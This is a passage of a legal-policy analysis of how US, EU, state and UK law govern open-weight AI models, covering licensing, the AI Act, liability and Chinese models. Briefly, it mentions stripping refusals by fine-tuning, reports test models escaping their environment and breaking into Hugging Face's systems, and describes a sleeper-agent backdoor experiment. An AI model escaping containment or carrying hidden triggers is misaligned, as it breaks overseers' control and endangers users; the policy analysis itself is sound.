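Mark and Scher mainly propose "approval regulation", which would require a developer to show that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They cite the agencies that certify aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as examples. They expect this approach to survive even if the First Amendment covers models, because courts accept some licensing of speech when the procedure is fair. They are much less hopeful about a plan to classify AI research as secret, which would restrain academic publication directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

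Given this uncertainty, Vagle concludes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, since a system designed as if weights were not speech could be struck down in its first lawsuit. The Supreme Court's licensing cases indicate which protections would be needed.

The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to either issue the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor, not the exhibitor, had to prove that the law did not protect the film, and a judge had to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant. The Court has relaxed some of these demands for permits that do not depend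 on content, such as permits for events in a public park, but it still requires clear standards and effective court review.

Current export licensing would do badly on these points. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of federal agencies. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have to start the lawsuit itself and keep the weights unpublished in the meantime. If Commerce simply added weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, it would recreate much of what the *Bernstein* panel found unconstitutional.

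Commerce might also lack the authority to do so. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation would need a new Act. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) likewise argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

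### The Berman Amendment

The government might try sanctions instead. Once the President has declared an emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him prohibit dealings with foreign countries, companies and people. Congress limited this power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which it widened in 1994. The amendment bars the President from using the Act to block imports or exports of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, in any format and whether free or for sale. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the Treasury applies this exemption to material that already exists, and compares the exemption with the export rules' exclusion for published material.

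Published weights have a reasonable claim to qualify, because the amendment's list of examples is open-ended and a finished file is the same for everyone who downloads it. Two federal judges read the amendment broadly in 2020, when they blocked parts of President Trump's ban on the video app TikTok. But TikTok carried videos people had made for others to watch, whereas a model generates new material on request. A court could decide that Congress meant to protect works such as books and films, but not the models that generate them.

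The Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran do not apply the exemption to software subject to the Export Administration Regulations. This excludes many private transfers of weights from the exemption, but not published weights. A developer who fine-tuned a model to order for a sanctioned customer would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because the fine-tuned weights would not have existed before the deal.

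The amendment would not defeat a licence requirement under the 2018 export control law, since it limits only the President's sanctions powers. It matters more for imports, where it could protect an American who downloads a foreign model.

### Two possible licences

Congress could require a licence for every open release of weights, or only for releases of models that scored above a set threshold on tests of their ability to help build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge would depend on how a court classified weights.

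| How the court classifies weights | Licence for every open release | Licence above a measured weapons capability |
|---|---|---|
| A tool outside the First Amendment | Probably survives | Survives |
| Code with both expressive and functional elements | Probably fails | Probably survives, if it has deadlines, clear standards and court review |
| Pure speech | Fails | Probably fails, unless the government can show a direct and immediate danger |

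The broad licence would cover translation models, students' experiments and thousands of minor variants that hobbyists publish. The government's interest in preventing attacks gives it no reason to hold these back, so the law would burden far more expression than necessary. Officials would also have to judge very different models with no obvious common standard, which would invite the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

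The narrower licence is more likely to survive a free speech challenge because it targets what a model can do, as the law in *Corley* did. Its legal footing would be strongest for hacking, where a test can measure whether the model breaks into a computer. A test for biological weapons may instead measure what the model tells a person. A court could treat a rule based on that as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. The licence could still be upheld, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful activities.

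The government would also have to show that the licence prevented some harm. That would be difficult if an equally capable model were already available, as the *Progressive* case showed with information about the hydrogen bomb. The government would also have to publish the threshold. A classified threshold, like the one in the June 2026 executive order, can work while testing is voluntary. But if a licence were compulsory and the threshold classified, a developer would not know whether it needed permission, and a judge would struggle to tell whether officials had applied the same standard to everyone.

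## Duties on developers who publish weights in EU and US state law

The EU's AI Act and new laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers publish weights without first getting a licence, but require them to publish documents and report serious accidents. The AI Act also requires them to test the most capable models. Most of these duties are the same for open and closed models. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, observes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish between the two, and names an exemption in the AI Act as a notable exception.

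### When an upload falls under the EU AI Act

Chapter V of the AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computational operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a large body of data takes about that much computing, so most well-known open-weight language models pass the test. The Commission, which alone enforces this chapter, will follow the guidelines, but they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

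The duties fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free, provided the upload is part of a commercial activity. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the repository that hosts it. Developers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based in it.

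A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a provider by clearly ruling out distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text in force since July 2026, lists four ordinary duties. Providers must:

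- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, for the authorities to see on request;
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

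Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of free and open-source models from the duties to document the model, inform other companies and appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, as the European Commission points out, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about that data, which most developers keep private.

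A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. The guidelines rule out research-only licences, limits based on the number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Meta's 700-million-user limit would therefore disqualify the Llama 3.2 licence.

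Kimi K3's licence would probably fail too. ComplexDiscovery reports that the licence requires large consumer products to credit the model and sets special terms for high-revenue resellers. The credit requirement is probably acceptable, but the Commission rejects the kind of terms set for resellers.

The Commission is more flexible than the Open Source Definition about safety. A licence can prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular users. Such a clause relies on users to obey it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

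Charging for access in other ways can also end the exemption. A developer may sell optional support, but it may not offer the model only through its own ad-funded website. The Commission treats collecting personal data as payment unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A developer whose download page asks for an email address for marketing could therefore lose its exemption. Developers may check users' identities, but the checks must not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that blocked foreign downloads to comply with a future US export rule might lose the EU exemption.

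### Systemic-risk models

The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate given earlier, the largest version of Llama 3.1 took nearly four times that number. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

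Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards these as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. This rule is sensible for open weights because their safeguards are easy to remove.

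The threshold now covers models that are well behind the best. The drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. By late July the Commission had said that the threshold was under review, according to ComplexDiscovery. Until it changes, a small company that publishes a mid-range model may have to prove that the model is well behind the best.

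### Which duties depend on control

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, from the start of the main training run through its use by the public. Providers can do this for a closed model, but for an open-weight model, each of the four duties changes once the developer publishes the weights.

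Developers and outsiders can evaluate an open-weight model at any time, but only an evaluation before release can lead the developer to keep the weights private. Most other ways to reduce risk also have to be used before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse harmful requests. After release, the developer can only publish warnings and a safer version.

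Developers can report only the incidents they know about, and the publisher of an open-weight model has to rely on news reports, researchers and victims to learn of them. The Act requires the publisher to report what it learns, but a duty to "keep track" of incidents achieves much less without records of how the model is used.

Protecting weights from theft makes sense only while they are secret, so the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, ends its security commitment for a model once the weights are public. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts any model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. One strong open release can therefore exempt every weaker closed model. This makes sense if a thief wants only general capability, but the exemption would also cover a closed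 model that is weaker overall yet better at one dangerous task.

As Özcan and colleagues note, the Code acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. The Code probably can't go further, but this limit makes the assessment before release far more important for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

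The Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Moonshot, two of the best-known publishers of open weights, are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

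### People who modify a published model

Someone who fine-tunes a published model can become the provider of the new version, but rarely does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

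To pass the threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model, someone fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model would have to train it on roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens. A run on 10 million tokens, which is ample for many changes in behaviour, would use about two-millionths of that computing. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others.

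Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. For other models, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its risk changes. Removing a model's trained refusals takes little computing but can change its risk greatly. The Commission could argue that such a change is significant anyway, because the one-third mark is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the mark, and a hobbyist could reasonably rely on that.

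The guidelines hold anyone who modifies a model on a large scale responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider can foresee small-scale fine-tuning and should take it into account before release. The provider of an open-weight model should therefore judge its risk by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals.

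### Fines and the power to order a recall

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the law firm Steptoe confirms that they did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the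 Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, intends to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

A recall order would work well against a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the order could make the developer delete its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but copies people had already downloaded would remain. EU lawmakers took account of this difficulty in their 2026 ban on "nudification" apps. The introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases.

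### SB 1047 and the attempt to require a shutdown

California's Senate Bill 1047, which lawmakers considered in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models whose training cost more than 100 million dollars and used more than 10^26 operations.

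It would also have required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which an early draft defined to include all copies of a model and all models derived from it. Open-source developers objected that they could not switch off a file on someone else's computer. The legislature narrowed the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. This made the duty workable, but it no longer covered published weights that the developer did not control.

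The rule on derived models was more demanding. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the new version did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fine-tuners became responsible for a new covered model only if they used at least that much computing and it cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047's computing threshold for modifications was 30 per cent of its main threshold, close to the one-third that the Commission later chose. But the bill explicitly made the original developer responsible for smaller changes, whereas the EU guidelines only imply this. A developer could have met the duty by building safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or by showing that the model could not cause critical harm even without them. If it could do neither, keeping the weights private would have been the safest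 course.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### The state laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. It drops the shutdown duty and does not make developers responsible for other people's versions of their models.

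SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. Llama 3.1's training compute falls between the two thresholds, so it would have counted as a systemic-risk model in Europe but would have fallen outside SB 53, even though Meta's revenue is far above 500 million dollars.

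Publishing weights counts as deployment in California because the law defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can share weights with outside testers before the duties of deployment begin.

The developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also publish a general safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights, a requirement that, like the one in the EU Code, no longer applies once the weights are public.

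Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

The definition of a catastrophe covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. But under the main provision, a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a downloaded model as a tool and directed each stage of the attack might cause enormous damage without triggering a report. This limit does not apply when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

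New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, including its revenue threshold. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It put the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The amended Act allows fines of up to $3 million for later violations.

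Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits. For an open-weight model, an auditor could usefully examine the tests and the decision to publish, but an audit months after the upload can improve only later releases.

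The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, not an executive order. A year later SB 53 was still in force and New York was registering developers.

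### One published model and a stranger's version

Suppose that in February 2027 an American company with $10 billion in revenue publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The licence is fully open. A stranger downloads the weights, spends $200 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, and posts the result under a new name.

| Law | What the company owes at release | What it owes afterwards | What the stranger owes |
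|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, usually before training ends; tests and risk reduction; technical documents; a copyright policy; a public training summary; an EU representative | Continued risk assessment; reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | Probably nothing, because the change uses far less than a third of the original computing |
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework and a report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments | Critical safety incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Probably nothing |
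| New York RAISE Act | Registration with the state; a public safety framework | Critical safety incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Probably nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No audit, because the stranger is not a large developer |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including from modified versions | Continuing responsibility for the stranger's version, but no duty to shut down copies it does not control | No duties as a developer, because the change is too small |

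Whether California's SB 53 imposes duties on someone who fine-tunes another developer's open-weight frontier model depends on how a court reads two definitions. Under the law, a fine-tuned model's computing total includes the original training, so the fine-tuned version is itself a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the person fine-tuning it has used almost none. The better reading is that this person has no duties under the law, since otherwise every hobbyist who adjusted a large open-weight model would have to publish a report on it.

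Suppose criminals use the stranger's version to attack a hospital network and patients die. Under the EU guidelines, serious incidents include those that a model leads to *indirectly*, so the company should report the attack to the AI Office if it learns that its model was involved. In California, the company would have to decide whether an altered copy under another name is still one of "its" models, whether enough people were hurt, and whether the criminals or the model directed the attack, and it might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

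The company's largest legal risk comes from what it did before the upload. If it negligently failed to test how the model behaved with its refusals removed, the Commission could fine it up to 300 million dollars, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. If the company broke its own published framework, California could seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation. If it tested the model properly, published honest results and followed its framework, it probably complied with SB 53 despite the attack.

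## Liability and bans on particular kinds of model

Governments can also act without regulating how openly models are released. They can ban models built for one harmful purpose, whether hosted or downloadable, or let people sue for harm that a model helped to cause. Such a ban affects few models. Lawsuits come after the harm, but the prospect of one may make developers more careful before release.

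### The EU ban on nudification apps

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that a new prohibition in the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

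A supplier breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a regulator can often prove that purpose from an app's sales page.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, a supplier can also break the ban unintentionally if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulator then does not have to prove purpose. It can test the system and compare the safeguards with the state of the art.

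The ban less clearly covers someone who only posts weights. It applies to an AI "system", and according to the AI Act's introduction, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, the ban covers a person who builds an app around the weights but not the person who posted them. The ban may also not cover a hobbyist, because only a commercial release counts as placing a system on the market.

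Lawmakers nevertheless seem to have expected the ban to cover some open releases. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. The amending regulation's introduction also lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, both of which a developer would have to apply before release. The ban applies much more clearly to a download that includes the software needed to make images than to a file of weights alone.

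The obligations of publishers of open-weight image models depend largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. If cheap fine-tuning counts, a publisher may comply as long as the downloadable model refuses such requests. Otherwise, the publisher needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A removable filter is unlikely to be enough in either case.

The AI Act excludes private individuals from its definition of a "deployer", so the ban on using such systems does not apply to them. National criminal law has to cover people who make the images at home.

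### The UK offences

In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", so the offence covers someone who only posts the weights of such a model, even for free, and someone who downloads and keeps them.

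Prosecutors have to show that somebody made or adapted the model to generate child sexual abuse imagery. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary models on such imagery, or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. The training data, the file's description and messages to buyers could all prove the purpose. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a model has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it.

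The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. The wording of section 72 supports this for general-purpose models, because a developer who makes a model for ordinary pictures has not made it for abuse images.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 takes effect only on a day that a minister sets by regulations under section 255. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June, and in late July the official text still listed section 72 as not in force.

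A related offence did begin on 29 June. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images, but not possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years. Purpose depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by writing "for artistic use only" on the download page. The supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. A publisher of weights would have to rely mainly on steps it took before release. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

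| Law | Status | Does it cover someone who only posts weights? | How the authorities prove purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Uncertain for bare weights; more likely if the download includes working software | The provider's own documents and advertising, or no proof of purpose if safeguards are inadequate |
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators | Not in force in late July 2026 | Yes | Evidence that someone made or adapted the model for this use |
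| UK offence on fake intimate image generators | In force since 29 June 2026 | Yes | What a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances |

This approach would work badly for hacking. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to own a model trained to make abuse images, but security teams need models that find and test software flaws. A ban based on a model's purpose would miss a general model that happened to be good at hacking, while one based on foreseeable output would also prohibit the tools that defenders use.

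### Suing the publisher for negligence

Suppose again that a stranger alters a copy of an American company's open-weight model, criminals use that copy to attack a hospital, and patients die. The patients' families might sue the company for negligence in a US state court. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths.

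Giving the model away would not protect the company. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares open-source developers' supposed immunity from liability to an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, which courts have largely abandoned. A disclaimer in the licence would not help much either, because the patients never agreed to it. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) found no precedent on whether releasing a model that later enables a large attack is negligent.

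People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they usually have no duty to control what strangers do. The families would argue that the company created the risk by publishing the weights. The company would cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to the victims of illegal shootings over how they marketed and distributed handguns. The court worried about liability to an almost unlimited number of people and thought the makers were too remote from the shooters, and a company that publishes weights for anyone to download is at least as remote from the people who misuse them.

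**Foreseeability and reasonable care.** The company could easily foresee that somebody would remove the model's refusals, but it is harder to show that it should have expected this model to make a hospital attack possible. The company's own tests would be important evidence. A jury could well find that publishing the model was careless if the tests showed it could break into hospital systems once its refusals were gone, but the claim would be much weaker if the company had tested properly and found little danger. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* complains that the standard of reasonable care is unclear and comes mainly from the practices of closed developers. The complaint is fair because a publisher of weights cannot monitor use as a host can.

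A deliberate crime often breaks the legal chain between a careless act and an injury, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A company that ignored evidence of its model's hacking ability could therefore still be liable if criminals used the model in an attack. This problem does not arise when the developer runs the model itself, because no outside criminal comes between the developer's conduct and the damage. For example, according to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

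A company that hosts a model may have records of an attacker's prompts, and a court can order it to produce them. The publisher of a downloaded model has no such records, and the industry letter on Microsoft's website acknowledges that modified versions are difficult to trace. If the attackers used a downloaded model, the families might never learn whose it was unless police seized the attackers' computer.

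Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken seek damages from several makers in proportion to their market share, because she could not tell whose pills they were. The pills were interchangeable, whereas AI models differ greatly in what they can do. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to guns in *Hamilton*.

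The company could also argue that the attackers would have succeeded with another free model, in which case its decision to publish would not have caused the deaths. The families would have the best chance of winning if the company had alarming test results, no comparable model was available, and police found the file. Businesses that lost only money would find it even harder to win, since negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses.

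### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. They do not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, therefore probably falls under the original 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

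The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

But the hospital patients' families would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A model that writes an effective attack program may be working exactly as designed, just as a stabbing does not make a sharp knife defective. A claim is easier to prove when a model fails its own user, for example by giving a patient a dangerous dose of medicine. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is also treated as the manufacturer of the new version.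 The stranger might therefore be liable if they could be found and the release counted as commercial.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts weights for research would normally qualify for this exclusion. If a company then builds a medical product on those weights, the company, not the university, is liable for the product.

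A business that gives weights away to win customers probably does not qualify. Under the directive, supply can be commercial even when it is free. The directive's introduction gives payment and the collection of personal data as examples of commercial supply, but does not directly address a free model used to advertise a paid service. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, treats free software as commercial when a company uses it to make money from other services, and a court might take the same approach. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also restricts some resellers, so the model may not count as open-source software.

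A company could still argue that a bare file of weights is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Its examples of such information are the contents of e-books and "mere source code". Weights seem closer to software because a computer runs them to produce a result, but the EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

### What hosting sites can and must do

A site such as Hugging Face can act against a model even when the developer is anonymous or abroad. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. For a hosting site, these include what it displays about a model's origin, how it checks uploaded files, and who may download them.

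The sites' legal duties mostly begin when they learn of a problem. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if the host does not know about the material and removes it quickly after finding out. The host must give people a way to report such material, and it must tell the uploader why something was removed. It has no general duty to inspect every file. If a model breaches the nudification ban, a report could therefore oblige the site to take the model down.

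The UK offences apply a similar rule to the generators themselves. A host that did not know a file was a prohibited generator commits no offence if it removes the file or disables access promptly after finding out. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a separate duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. That duty covers the images, so the model that made them would still be available after they were removed.

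In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over material that other people provide. It probably covers uploaded weights too. It does not protect a site from federal criminal charges, or a developer from claims over a model it created.

Hosts cannot tell a model's purpose from its weights, so they have to rely on its name, description, sample images and users' reports. Running the model to check could produce illegal material. The UK factsheet describes a partial solution, a power for ministers to let approved organisations possess abuse-image generators for testing.

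Removing a model, or limiting access to applicants who pass real checks, works best when the model is obscure and few people have downloaded it. Removal may be the most useful step for such models.

### Safe harbours and who is left to sue

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer proposed a safe harbour that would protect American laboratories from certain claims under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The laboratories want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. To qualify, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

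The proposal aims to give developers an alternative to Chinese models. It argues that American releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around, and that competition between companies hosting the same weights would push prices towards the cost of computing. The evaluation is an important safeguard, but a release schedule would pressure evaluators to approve a model in time.

The safe harbour protects against antitrust claims, so the objection that it leaves victims without a defendant has limited force. The hospital patients' families could still sue for negligence, although the company would cite the independent evaluation as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The safe harbour is most likely to bar claims by customers and competitors harmed by cooperation that went beyond security.

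The objection is much stronger against a shield from liability for the harm a model causes. The R Street Institute's *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield* describes such a shield, from a report by Haiman Wong. The original developer is often the only participant who could be made to pay, because the attackers may be unidentifiable, the person who altered the model may have no money, and US law may protect the hosting site.

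Lawmakers could limit a liability shield to developers that meet a safety standard. A comment to NTIA by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. This would reward careful developers, but someone injured by a certified model would still bear the cost. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1986, when it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up a compensation fund, which it later financed with a tax on each dose. Free model downloads involve no sale to tax, so a fund for AI victims would need another source of money, such as a levy on developers' revenue.

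## Restrictions on using Chinese open-weight models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Export controls, licences and lawsuits work best against developers that American officials or courts have authority over, and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, is in China. But the US government has authority over people who use Kimi K3 in the United States, especially its own agencies and the companies that sell to them.

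An American company can run one of these models without dealing with its developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Its AI assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or held a commercial agreement with one. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2 product.

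### Four different worries

A developer can train a model to act normally until a certain phrase or date appears in the prompt, and nobody can spot this by reading the weights. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour is possible, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has trained a model this way. Running a model on an American server keeps private data out of China but does not remove behaviour built into the weights.

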